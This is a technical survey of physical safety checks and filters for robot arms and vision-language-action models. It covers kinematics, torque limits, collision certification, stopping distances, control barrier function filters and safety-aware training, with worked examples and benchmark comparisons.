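An arm with six joints usually has a finite number of joint configurations that reach a given full pose, but an arm with seven has either none or infinitely many. The extra joint helps the arm reach around obstacles, but software can't test every configuration, so it often searches numerically from an initial guess. *A Framework for Combining Optimization-Based and Analytic Inverse Kinematics* (Cohn, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such searches may fail often when they must also avoid collisions. A failed search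 therefore doesn't prove that the pose is impossible, and a search from another starting point may succeed. The authority should still withhold approval, because it has no joint configuration to approve, but "no solution found" is a more accurate reason than "impossible".

Some reachable poses are also best avoided. At a singularity, the number of solutions changes, and close to one a small movement of the gripper can require a very large movement of the joints. *Static and Plugged* (2025) lists three kinds for a six-joint arm:

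- At a shoulder singularity, the centre of the wrist lies on the axis of the first joint, which leaves that joint's angle undetermined.
- At an elbow singularity, the arm is fully extended or fully folded.
- At a wrist singularity, the fifth joint is at 0 or 180°, so that the fourth and sixth joints have interdependent angles.

The two-link arm has an elbow singularity at its full reach of 0.90 m. If the gripper moves outwards at 0.1 m/s, the elbow has to turn at 20° per second when the gripper is at 0.70 m, 86° per second at 0.89 m and 272° per second at 0.899 m. A slow command can therefore exceed a joint's speed limit in the last centimetre, and a check of the final pose alone would miss this.

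A vision-language model is a poor substitute for these calculations. *PhysV2A* (2026), a system for turning video into robot motion, uses one only to generate a semantic mask that constrains the motion. It calculates reachability and inverse kinematics from the robot's geometry.

### Torque and acceleration

An arm that can reach a pose may not be strong enough to get there at the proposed speed. The relation between motion and torque is the manipulator equation, which Khatib, in *Dynamics*, derives in the form

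τ = M(q)q̈ + v(q, q̇) + g(q)

Here q is the list of joint positions, q̇ their velocities and q̈ their accelerations. The other terms are as follows.

- τ is the torque that the motor at each joint must supply.
- M(q) is the mass matrix, which gives the torque needed to accelerate the joints, including the effect of each joint's acceleration on the others. It depends on q because an extended arm is harder to swing than a folded one.
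- v(q, q̇) is the effect of centrifugal and Coriolis forces, which arise from the motion itself. Doubling all the joint speeds quadruples it.
- g(q) is the torque needed to hold the arm and its load up against gravity.

The authority computes τ throughout the proposed motion and compares it with what each joint can deliver. (That limit itself can change with temperature and wear, which is a separate question.)

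Suppose an arm of negligible weight holds a 5 kg box straight out, 1 m from the shoulder. Holding the box still takes a shoulder torque of 5 × 9.81 × 1, or about 49 Nm. Accelerating it upwards at 2 m/s² takes another 5 × 2 × 1, or 10 Nm, for a total of about 59 Nm. The velocity term is zero here because, with only one joint moving, the centrifugal force points along the arm and has no turning effect. A shoulder that can supply 55 Nm can therefore hold the box but can't accelerate it at this rate, so it passes a static check and fails a dynamic one.

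The arm can still lift the box at any acceleration below 55/5 − 9.81, or 1.19 m/s². When the arm lowers the box, gravity helps to start the descent, but braking at 2 m/s² takes the same 59 Nm as lifting at that acceleration, so the arm could easily begin a descent that it cannot stop in time. The check therefore has to cover the end of the motion as well as the start.

*Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) notes that even powerful factory arms have actuator limits, although engineers can typically design controllers as if those limits did not exist. That assumption is reasonable for a motion someone has tested in advance, but less so for one a model has just generated. An arm without enough torque will fall behind its planned path, so a collision check that assumed that path no longer applies.

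### Collisions between waypoints

A planner usually describes a motion as a series of waypoints, and the standard collision check tests every link of the arm at each one. An elbow moving at 1 m/s with waypoints 0.1 s apart travels 10 cm between tests, which is enough to pass through a narrow post without the check detecting a collision. Adding waypoints shrinks these gaps but does not remove them.

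Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LARC*, close the gaps by bounding where each link could be during a whole interval of time. They enclose the link in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, at its position halfway through the interval. They then enlarge the capsule by the furthest that any point on it could travel in half the interval,

b = h Σ aⱼωⱼ

where h is half the length of the interval, ωⱼ is the highest speed of joint j during it, and aⱼ is the greatest distance from that joint's axis to any point on the capsule. If the enlarged capsule stays more than 10 mm from every obstacle, so does the link for the entire interval.

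Suppose the interval lasts 0.2 s and two joints move the link, one at 0.5 rad/s from 0.6 m away and the other at 0.8 rad/s from 0.3 m away. Then the enlargement b is 0.1 × (0.30 + 0.24), or 54 mm, so the test needs a gap of more than 64 mm at the midpoint. If the gap is only 50 mm, the result is inconclusive, and the method splits the interval in two. The enlargement falls to 27 mm for each half, so gaps of 60 mm and 45 mm at the new midpoints are both sufficient. The method keeps splitting only where a test fails, up to nine times, so it does little computation for parts of the path far from any obstacle.

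Feng and colleagues tested this on 160 simulated paths of a six-joint arm, with 40 in each of four scenes. A standard planner produced half of the paths, and the other half went directly from start to goal regardless of obstacles. A separate collision checker tested the paths at 250 points per second and found collisions in 21 of the 80 direct paths and none of the planned ones.

| Scene | Paths with a collision | Paths certified | Clear paths rejected |
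|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Easy window | 5 | 29 | 6 |
| Medium window | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Easy shelf | 8 | 23 | 9 |

The method certified none of the 21 colliding paths. The sample is small, but Feng and colleagues also prove that a certified path keeps its clearance at every moment.

However, the method also wrongly blocked 27 of the 139 paths that the separate checker found clear. These included 22 of the 80 planned paths, which a working robot would have been right to use. The false blocks occur because the capsules are fatter than the real links, the formula adds up the worst case for every joint, and the method adds a 10 mm margin on top. They cluster in tight spaces, where a robot that picks goods from shelves spends much of its time.

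A check took a median of 82 ms, compared with 801 ms for dividing the whole path finely. An 82 ms check is fast enough to run once per action chunk, but too slow to run on every command if the robot receives twenty a second.

The proof assumes that the obstacles do not move and that the arm follows the path exactly, and it does not cover collisions between parts of the arm. The proof also covers only the arm's links. *VLPSA* (2026), a safety filter for VLA models, points out that the arm's effective geometry changes when it grasps something. If an arm picks up a 40 cm pipe, the pipe needs its own capsule. Otherwise, the check will certify a path that keeps the arm clear even if the pipe would hit an obstacle.

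### Stopping distance and reachable sets

Reachability analysis bounds every position that a robot could occupy over some period. LARC does so for an arm on one fixed path. For a wheeled robot, the simplest version is the stopping distance, and Or applies it to the warehouse robot:

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a) + margin

Here v is the speed, t the delay between perceiving an obstacle and starting to brake, and a the braking deceleration. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s and braking at 1.6 m/s², the robot covers 0.30 m before it starts to brake and 0.45 m while braking. Adding a margin of 0.2 m brings the total to 0.95 m.

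If something blocks the robot's view and leaves only 0.8 m of reliable clearance, the authority cannot approve the command unchanged. Setting the stopping distance to 0.8 m and solving for v gives a maximum speed of about 1.04 m/s, so slowing the robot by 13% would be enough. This limit also depends on the floor and the load. If a heavy pallet reduced the braking to 1.2 m/s², the robot would need 1.10 m to stop from 1.2 m/s, and the maximum speed for the same 0.8 m clearance would drop to 0.94 m/s.

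Because a robot needs distance to stop, it can be "collision-free" without being "safe". *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) calls a state collision-free if the robot is not touching an obstacle now, and safe if some control can also keep it from ever touching one. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.2 m/s toward a crate that fills the aisle 0.40 m ahead. It is touching nothing, but it needs 0.45 m to stop even if it brakes at once, so it is in what engineers call an inevitable collision state. A check for contact alone would keep passing the robot until it hit the crate.

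Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a general method for computing the complete set of safe states. It works backwards from collisions to find every state from which no control input can prevent one, and the remaining states are safe. A robot that discovers its surroundings through its sensors would need to recompute this set after every observation. The standard computation, on a grid of states, is too slow for that, so engineers mostly use it offline.

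*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, describes reachability-based trajectory design, which does most of the computation in advance. Engineers define a family of motions by a few parameters, such as speed and turning rate. Before the robot runs, they compute every state it could reach during those motions, including the controller's tracking error. While the robot runs, the planner rules out some parameters based on the obstacles that the sensors detect and chooses among the rest. Every motion in the family ends by braking to a stop, so if no new motion passes, the robot finishes the last approved one and stands still. As with LARC, the computed sets are larger than the real ones, so the planner will reject some safe motions.

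An action chunk from a VLA model does not come from such a family. Fail-safe motion planning, another method in the survey, may suit it better. The planner follows its intended path only while a second path branches off it to states from which the vehicle can stay safe. An authority could apply the same rule to chunks and approve one only if the robot could still stop safely at its end.

### Why learned models propose impossible actions

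Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that some impossible actions have a structural cause that more data will not remove, which suggests that these checks will still be needed as training improves. They define an action hallucination as an action that would break physical laws or the constraints of the environment, such as moving the gripper through a solid object. Their analysis assumes the model has complete and correct information about the scene, so the errors they derive come from generating the action and not from perception.

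The analysis covers models that, like the π series, turn random noise into a continuous action. The noise lets the model produce different actions in the same scene. The conversion is continuous, so a small enough change in the noise makes only a small change in the action.

Suppose a robot has to get past a kitchen island, and a model turns a noise value into a route. One value produces a route to the left of the island, and another produces a route to the right. If the noise changes gradually from the first value to the second, the route also changes gradually, so somewhere in between it runs into the island. Noise values close to that point also produce collisions, so a model that can produce both routes this way must have a nonzero probability of proposing a collision.

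Soh and Lim also derive a minimum for the share of invalid actions, H. The valid options lie at least 2W apart in the space of actions, with a forbidden band of width W around each. L is the fastest rate at which the action can change as the noise changes. If pᵢ is the probability of option i, then

H ≥ Σ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) + W/L) − pᵢ] − q(R)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The tail term q(R) is the probability that the noise falls more than R from the centre, where the limit L might not hold. Strictly, each pᵢ counts only noise within that radius.

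If two options are equally likely, the ratio W/L is 0.1 and the tail term is ignored, at least about 8% of the samples are invalid. The model does best by dividing the noise down the middle, so that noise below −0.1 in some direction gives the left route and noise above 0.1 gives the right. Each side has a probability of 46%, and the strip between them, which produces the invalid samples, has the remaining 8%. The formula gives the same total, because each option contributes 0.50 − 0.46, or 0.04.

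A model can reduce this share by switching more sharply between the options, which means a larger L. At a ratio of 0.01, the minimum share is 0.8%, so a robot that faces such a choice a thousand times a day would still average at least eight invalid proposals a day. But developers generally prefer smooth models, which are associated with more stable training and steadier robot behaviour.

Soh and Lim tested the argument on two small generators whose actions were points on a plane. The valid actions formed separate strips, and the training data contained no invalid examples. They drew a million samples from the trained generators for each configuration. Some samples fell in the gaps between strips, and the share of these invalid samples could rise roughly in proportion to the number of strips. This supports the argument, but it does not show how often a full-sized robot model fails this way.

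The result holds only if the model covers both options, a forbidden region separates them, and the conversion from noise to action is continuous. It therefore does not apply to a model that chooses its actions as discrete tokens, although such a model can propose impossible actions for other reasons. It may also not apply to a single small command, since a robot several metres from the island can safely move a centimetre in any direction. Soh and Lim respond that the problem returns with action chunks, because a chunk commits the robot to a longer stretch of one route.

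One remedy is for the model to drop an option. A robot that always goes left around the island has no gap to cross, and it loses little when either route would do. Soh and Lim mainly propose making a discrete choice first, left or right, and letting the continuous generator fill in the details. They cite two systems built this way that performed better. However, a higher-level planner then has to make the choice, and it can be wrong.

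*MOSS* (2026) makes the choice explicit by generating actions from a different noise distribution for each option. In tests on six simulated and three real tasks, the robot took the chosen option up to 100% of the time. On real robots, it followed the choice 43.3 percentage points more often than a similar model that received the choice as an input. These figures don't measure how many proposed actions were invalid. The noise distributions are normal and therefore unbounded, so an in-between action should be less likely but is probably still possible.

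If the authority detects every invalid proposal, it can also refuse each one and ask for another sample. When 8% of proposals are invalid, the chance that two independent samples are both invalid is only 0.6%.

### Precise contact and long tasks

Putting a peg in a hole or grasping a mug by its side leaves very little room for error, and a model can fail even when there is only one valid option. Soh and Lim describe the valid actions as a thin tube around an ideal set. In their mug example, seven numbers describe an action, but an ideal grasp has only two free choices, the angle around the mug and the height. The other five numbers must be right to within the tolerance. Halving the tolerance therefore shrinks the tube's volume by a factor of about 32 (2⁵), so the model has to concentrate its actions about 32 times as densely to keep the same success rate.

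A model can avoid invalid actions only by mapping many separate noise values to the same action or by squeezing a large region of noise into a tiny region of actions. π-type models cannot map separate noise values to the same action, at least in theory, because each of their steps is reversible. They can squeeze the region gradually over many refinement steps, and the number of steps required grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Soh and Lim suggest that this is why such models do relatively well on contact tasks. They also suggest correcting the last small error outside the model, with a low-level controller or touch sensors.

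A robot is more likely to fail on a task with more steps. If it has at most a 99% chance of making a useful, valid move at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

If a system generates many candidate plans and checks each one, the reliability of the accepted plans depends heavily on how often the model's candidates are valid. Suppose a checker accepts every valid plan and wrongly accepts 1% of invalid ones. If 5% of the candidates are valid, then for every 1,000 candidates it accepts 50 valid plans and an average of 9.5 invalid ones, so 16% of the accepted plans are invalid. If only 0.5% of candidates are valid, as may happen in a longer task, that share rises to 67%, even though the checker is just as accurate.

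Soh and Lim conclude that a planner should use the results of checks to improve its next proposals, instead of sampling again from the same distribution. For example, it could check intermediate steps and discard every plan that begins with an impossible one. A failed check would probably help the planner more if it included the reason, such as a collision between the elbow and the top shelf.

### What the calculations take for granted

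All of these checks are calculations about a model of the robot, its load and its surroundings, so their results depend on that model being accurate. Wan and colleagues say the same of formal methods in general, whose guarantees hold only when the criteria, the state estimate and the assumed dynamics represent the task accurately. The crate missing from the warehouse map was an error in the model of the surroundings.

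Errors in the model of the robot itself can be harder to notice. Tedrake observes that engineers can model the same arm with rigid or slightly flexible links, and that motors that fully control the joint angles may not control the flexing. A check that assumes rigid links could approve a precise insertion that the real arm misses because it bends under load.

The load is often the least certain input. If the 5 kg box really weighs 6 kg, holding it takes 59 Nm, so the 55 Nm shoulder that passed the static check cannot keep it still. An authority can guard against this by using the heaviest plausible load, and Wan and colleagues describe reachability methods that allow for uncertain mass and inertia in this way. But assuming even a slightly heavier load leaves much less torque for acceleration. If the box could weigh anything up to 5.5 kg, the arm can accelerate it upward at no more than 0.19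 m/s², compared with 1.19 m/s² for a known 5 kg.

Measuring the load recovers some of that. The robot could raise the box slowly, hold it still and read the torque at the shoulder. A reading of 51.5 Nm would mean the box weighs 5.25 kg, and the authority could then allow an acceleration of about 0.67 m/s².

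## Should an unsafe action be corrected, and by what?

An authority can correct an unsafe command instead of refusing it. For example, the warehouse robot with only 0.8 m of clearance could go ahead once the authority had slowed it by 13%. A safety filter makes such corrections automatically by replacing an unsafe command with the closest command that meets the constraints. It leaves safe commands unchanged. The robot can keep working after a correction, but it then makes a movement that its model did not generate.

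### Control barrier functions

Most of the safety filters that researchers have added to VLA models use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's state x that is positive when the state is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The safe set is

C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}

A filter that waited until h reached zero would act too late, since the robot might still be moving fast. Chen and Chandra (2026), in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, describe the usual remedy, which is to limit how quickly h may fall:

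dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that engineers choose. When h is large, the robot may approach the boundary quickly. The limit tightens as h shrinks, and at h = 0 the right-hand side is zero, so h cannot fall any further. A robot that starts inside the safe set and always meets this condition therefore stays inside it.

Suppose the warehouse robot drives straight at a wall at 1.2 m/s and must stay at least 0.2 m away. Then h is the distance to the wall minus 0.2 m. Since h decreases at the robot's speed v, the condition becomes v ≤ αh. The table gives the speed after filtering for two values of α.

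| Distance to wall | h | Speed with α = 1 per second | Speed with α = 4 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.8 m | 1.2 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 1.4 m | 1.2 m | 1.2 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.4 m | 0.4 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.4 m/s |

With α = 1, the robot starts to slow 1.4 m from the wall and approaches the 0.2 m line without crossing it. With α = 4, it keeps its full speed until 0.5 m, which saves time but requires harder braking. The deceleration needed when the filter first takes effect is αv, which is 1.2 m/s² for α = 1 and 4.8 m/s² for α = 4. If the robot can brake at only 1.6 m/s², it needs 0.45 m to stop, so with α = 4 it stops 5 cm from the wall. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) object more generally that conventional barrier filters enforce safety at the present instant without checking whether a robot with limited actuators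 can still recover. Their own filter also requires that a backup manoeuvre remain safe for some time ahead.

When the robot can move in more than one direction, many commands may satisfy the condition. The filter picks one by solving a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve very quickly:

minimise ‖u − u_model‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here u_model is the model's command and u is the command the robot will carry out. Suppose α = 1, the robot is 0.6 m from the wall, and the model's command is 1.2 m/s towards the wall and 0.3 m/s along it. The filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.4 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged. Stopping would also satisfy the condition, but it is further from the model's command. Each additional obstacle adds another condition, and sometimes no command satisfies them all.

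The choice of α can also depend on what is in front of the robot. In Chen and Chandra's system, a vision-language model scores how strongly the robot should yield to whatever the camera shows, and the score adjusts α within a cap set by distance and speed. With obstacles in the same position, the robot left 0.405 m more room for a person than for a harmless object. The model took 0.158 s per answer on average, more than nine control periods, so the controller keeps using the latest score until the next one arrives.

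### AEGIS and its 1,600 episodes

In the wall example, h was a simple subtraction. A VLA model receives only images, so h has to be computed from them before a barrier filter can work. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *VLSA* with a system named AEGIS, which works in four steps.

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one obstacle most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
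2. An object detector finds that obstacle in the image, and depth readings from two cameras turn the region into a cloud of points in space. The software discards the 20% of points furthest from the centre and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
3. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses those points. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper, and h is the distance between the two.
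4. Twenty times a second, a quadratic program adjusts the model's command if it would break the barrier condition.

The filter uses α = 10 per second, which is permissive. It does not limit a gripper moving towards the obstacle at 0.2 m/s until the gap shrinks to 2 cm. Filtering takes 0.356 ms per step, less than 2% of the control cycle.

Hu and colleagues also built a benchmark, SafeLIBERO, by adding everyday objects as obstacles to 16 simulated LIBERO tasks. Each task has two versions, one with the obstacle near the target and one with it in the arm's path. Each version has 50 episodes, for a total of 1,600. They ran π0.5 with and without AEGIS, first letting the gripper change only its position, then letting it rotate as well.

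| Setting | Collision-free, π0.5 alone | Collision-free, with AEGIS | Task completed, π0.5 alone | Task completed, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Full motion | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The gain in safety is far too large to be chance. Task completion also rose, which is more surprising because a filter only interferes with the model. Hu and colleagues attribute this to cascading failures in the unfiltered runs, where the arm knocked over an obstacle that then hid or blocked the target. However, completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3% in the suite of long tasks with full motion.

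### Why a filter with a proof still allowed collisions

AEGIS has a theorem that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, but 31% of episodes with full motion included a collision. The theorem assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and that each ellipsoid completely encloses the object it represents. The vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, or the detector located the object inaccurately. The step that discards 20% of the points can also remove part of the obstacle, such as the spout of a jug, which makes the ellipsoid too small.

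The theorem also covers only the gripper. Nothing in the quadratic program stops the elbow from sweeping a bottle off the table.

Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception, but later results suggest that perception was only part of the problem. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a filter of the same design that took the obstacle's outline from the simulator, so it could not pick the wrong object. Collisions still occurred in 20.8% of episodes, averaged over the same suites. The two programs differ in other ways, but if perception were the main cause, a filter with perfect information about the obstacle should have had far fewer collisions.

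*VLPSA* deals with the other cause by covering the whole arm and anything it holds. It builds a 3D map of occupied space from depth sensors instead of relying on a vision-language model to name an obstacle. It then solves Poisson's equation to get one smooth function that is zero on every surface and positive in free space. The filter applies the barrier condition at many points on the arm and the held object. On SafeLIBERO, this raised the share of collision-free episodes from 23.1% to 91.2%. The guarantee depends on the sensors never underestimating the size of an obstacle.

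### Does a route around the obstacle help?

A barrier filter can also leave a robot stuck. Suppose the warehouse robot drives straight at the middle of a pillar. The nearest safe command reduces its forward speed but adds no sideways motion, because the model's command had none. The robot stops safely in front of the pillar and stays there while its model keeps commanding it forward. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) lists such unwanted resting points and endless loops among the side effects of these filters.

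Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, try to solve this by giving the filter a route around the obstacle. Their method adds up the movements in the model's action chunk to predict the gripper's path. If the path enters the obstacle's ellipsoid, the method draws one route to the left and one to the right, each with points where the gripper enters the detour, leaves it and rejoins the original path. It scores both routes for clearance, progress, length and deviation. It then adds a term to the quadratic program that pulls the gripper towards the next point on the better route, while keeping the barrier condition in force.

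In the paper's comparison on SafeLIBERO, AEGIS avoided collisions in 64.7% of episodes and the new method in 69.1%. Each method ran 80 episodes in each of four suites, so these averages correspond to 207 and 221 of 320 episodes. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 24% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from the new method being about 3 points worse to 12 points better, so the overall gap is within sampling noise. The share of episodes that were both successful and collision-free rose less, from 47.2% to 49.7%, a difference of eight episodes.

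The whole gain came from the suite of tasks that involve picking up objects and putting them in a basket, where collision-free episodes rose from 45 to 61 out of 80. Chance would produce a gap that large in at least one of four suites only about 3% of the time, so the method may really help there. In the other three suites combined, it had 160 collision-free episodes and AEGIS had 162. If both methods started from identical scenes, comparing matched episodes might detect a smaller effect, but that requires the outcome of each pair, not just the totals.

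### Where a correction leaves the robot

A detour that avoids an obstacle can still make the task fail. A VLA model learns from demonstrations, most of which move the arm along much the same path. When a filter pushes the arm off that path, the camera images no longer resemble the training data, and the model's next commands may be poor. Hu and colleagues observed this with AEGIS, which sometimes lifted the gripper higher than in most of the training data. The arm then moved erratically and failed to return to its target.

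Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured the effect on a real Franka arm. In one task the arm had to put a sponge in a basket, and in the other it had to close a drawer. An obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. They trained two models, π0.5 and GR00T, on three kinds of demonstrations with the same number of recordings in each set:

- ordinary demonstrations, in which the arm took the direct path and nothing blocked it;
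- varied demonstrations, also without a blocking obstacle, in which the arm took curved or offset paths;
- avoidance demonstrations, in which the arm went over or around a blocking obstacle.

The table gives the share of tasks completed, with 20 runs behind each figure.

| Task and model | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, with filter | Varied, with filter | Avoidance, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
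| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Every unfiltered run in this table included a collision, and none of the 240 filtered runs did. With ordinary demonstrations, however, π0.5 completed only one task in twenty when the filter was on. A robot that avoids collisions but rarely finishes its task is of little use, and its operators would be tempted to switch the filter off.

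The varied demonstrations repaired most of this damage, even though they contained no blocking obstacles. The arm had been in more places during training, so a push from the filter was less likely to take it somewhere unfamiliar. Variety seems to matter more than quantity, since completion rose with the number of different ways around the obstacle in the training set while the set stayed the same size. Some of the benefit also carried over between tasks. When Huang and colleagues combined avoidance demonstrations for the sponge with ordinary ones for the drawer, the filtered π0.5 closed the drawer in 65% of runs.

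### Choosing another of the model's own proposals

Many VLA models give a different action chunk each time they run, so the authority could sample several and use one that is safe, instead of computing a correction with a quadratic program. The robot would then stay closer to behaviour that the model learned. Extra proposals help most when they are independent of one another.

Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, found that proposals from the same situation are far from independent. When the first action chunk from π0.5 was unsafe on one set of LIBERO tasks, all 64 alternatives were also unsafe in 43% of cases. A chunk counted as unsafe if the arm hit itself, pushed other objects, pressed too hard or tilted a carried object.

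Even when a safe alternative exists, the authority has to identify it. Bolla first used an exact copy of the simulator to predict the outcome of each candidate action chunk. If the first chunk broke a rule, the filter tested 15 more and chose the one with the fewest violations, or a short lifting motion if that was better. This raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on LIBERO and its altered version, LIBERO-Plus.

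A real robot has no exact copy of the world, so Bolla trained networks to predict which candidate actions would break a rule. Across all situations, the best network ranked a dangerous case above a safe one 86% of the time. But a network given only the current state, without the proposed action, did just as well, because the networks had mostly learned which situations were dangerous. When ranking candidate actions within one situation, they were right only 55 to 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. An authority using such a network could raise an alarm but would choose the next action poorly.

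Even the exact simulator improved safety much less when positions were slightly wrong. On one set of tasks, a median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain, partly because objects then appeared to have moved already and the filter could no longer flag new violations. On a set of longer tasks, it removed about a third. The simulation was also far too slow, taking 5 to 8 seconds for each unsafe proposal on a robot that needed a new decision every quarter of a second. Trying only the lifting motions, with no ranking of alternatives, came within 0.8 and 3.5 points of the full method on the two sets of tasks. For π0.5, at least, a simple safe motion seems to help more than choosing among many of the model's own proposals.

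### Where should safety sit?

All of these filters act after the model has produced its commands. Researchers disagree about whether that is the best place for a safety mechanism.

Kim and colleagues, who want separate modules that the model cannot bypass, add that engineers can test and update such modules without retraining the model. They also warn that several strict modules can together stop a robot from ever moving. In their example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A module with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would freeze with the pan in its hand. If the modules share information, the first can instead increase the distance the second keeps from the child from the usual 0.3 m to 1.0 m, and the robot can put the pan down somewhere further away. Kim and colleagues ran no experiments to support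 this design argument.

#### Inside the generation of the action

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies the constraint while the model, π0.5, is generating its actions. π0.5 refines random noise into a chunk of ten actions over ten rounds. After each round, the method predicts where the gripper would go and checks the barrier condition at all ten steps. If the path comes too close to an obstacle, the method makes the smallest correction that fixes the whole path and passes the result to the next round, so the model can adapt the rest of its motion. By contrast, a filter that checks one command at a time can start to turn the robot away only when the obstacle is near.

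On SafeLIBERO, English and colleagues' method avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes and completed 81.6% of tasks, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. On long tasks, it completed 76.8%, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS. These are the best results for the approach, but the comparison is uneven because the method took obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find the obstacles with cameras. The method also seems to have had more time. AEGIS stopped episodes in the three shorter suites at 300 steps, but English and colleagues' method averaged 399 and 484 steps on two tasks in those suites. The gain in safety is larger than chance would explain, though perfect obstacle positions could account for it.

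The method also works on whole chunks, and a chunk of ten actions lasts half a second. An obstacle can enter the workspace after the model has issued a chunk, so *VLPSA* argues for checking each command at the control rate.

#### Reading the model's attention

To reach for a bowl, a model has to pick the bowl out of the image, and a filter can use that information to tell the target from obstacles. Park, Zhang and colleagues found one attention head in π0.5, a small component that weights parts of the image, that reliably concentrates on the object the arm is about to approach. Their system, KNOWS, treats that object as the target and everything else as an obstacle. If no object stands out, it treats them all as obstacles. Reading the attention takes 0.8 ms, so KNOWS can update the target at every step, whereas filters like AEGIS run their slow vision-language model once at the start of an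 episode. A separate tracker follows the objects as they move.

The table compares KNOWS with the filter that received the obstacle's outline from the simulator but never updated it. Each figure is the share of episodes with a collision, averaged over the four suites.

| Obstacles | No filter | Filter fixed at the start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 82.3% | 20.8% | 27.4% |
| Moving | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% |

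The fixed filter was almost useless once obstacles moved, while KNOWS did about as well as before. But KNOWS both uses the model's attention and tracks objects, and the fixed filter does neither, so a filter that only tracked obstacles might have achieved much of the same gain. With stationary obstacles, KNOWS had somewhat more collisions than the fixed filter, which had perfect information. The complete KNOWS system also takes 49.3 ms per step, which leaves almost no slack in a 50 ms control cycle.

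#### Training the model to be safe

If the model itself proposed safe actions, the filter would have less to correct. SafeVLA trains a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and receives a reward for completing the task, subject to a limit on unsafe behaviour. *SafeDojo* (2026) does the trying inside a learned video model that predicts what the camera would show, so no real robot has to crash. One network scores progress on the task and another predicts the chance of contact at each step. Training then favours attempts with a high value of

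A = A_task − η A_cost

where the two terms compare an attempt's progress and predicted risk with those of other attempts at the same task. The weight η rises whenever the average predicted risk is above a set budget and falls when it is below.

*SafeDojo* compared several methods on SafeLIBERO, all starting from the same OpenVLA model trained on collision-free demonstrations. The figures are the share of episodes that succeeded without a collision.

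| Method | Obstacle near the target | Obstacle in the path |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| With the AEGIS filter | 28.5% | 30.5% |
| SafeVLA | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| SafeDojo | 53.3% | 49.6% |

SafeDojo's lead in the first column is larger than sampling noise. In the second column, which covers obstacle positions that did not appear in training, the two trained models score about the same. On five real tasks, SafeDojo completed 70% of runs without a collision, though the number of runs was modest.

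The filter made performance worse in this test, cutting task completion from 52.1% to 32.4% with the obstacle near the target. This fits the finding that a corrected robot loses its way. Of the tasks completed with the filter, 88% were free of collisions, compared with 75% for the starting model. So AEGIS's large benefit with π0.5 doesn't necessarily carry over to another model.

But even the best trained model failed or hit something in almost half its episodes. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), another simulated benchmark, similarly found that more varied training data made models safer but did not fully solve the problem. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter from their retrained π0.5, 80% of runs with familiar obstacles were collision-free after training on varied demonstrations, and 65% after training on avoidance demonstrations. With unfamiliar obstacles, those shares fell to 50% and 35%.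 With the filter on, every run was collision-free.

That is the best evidence for using both training and filtering, which fix different faults. The filter prevents the collision, and the training lets the robot carry on afterwards. *SAFTER* puts the filter inside the training loop, so that the model also learns how its commands will be altered. When Cinun and Hu replaced the exact calculation of the filter's effect with a crude approximation, success in a strongly altered environment fell from 61.4% to 6.2%.

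### Does the checker have to be independent?

Kim and colleagues want a guardrail that shares no parameters or training objectives with the model it checks, and shares as little training data as possible. The filters tested here meet this standard to different degrees. *VLPSA* comes close, because it computes its constraint from a map of occupied space rather than from anything the VLA model has learned.

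AEGIS shares no parameters with π0.5, but its vision-language model uses an image from the same camera. If the milk carton is out of that camera's view, π0.5 may drive the gripper into it and AEGIS may never detect it. AEGIS has a second depth camera behind the scene, but uses it only to measure an obstacle it has already identified. Kim and colleagues also concede that models from different developers may share training data and design choices, so two models with separate parameters may still misjudge the same scene.

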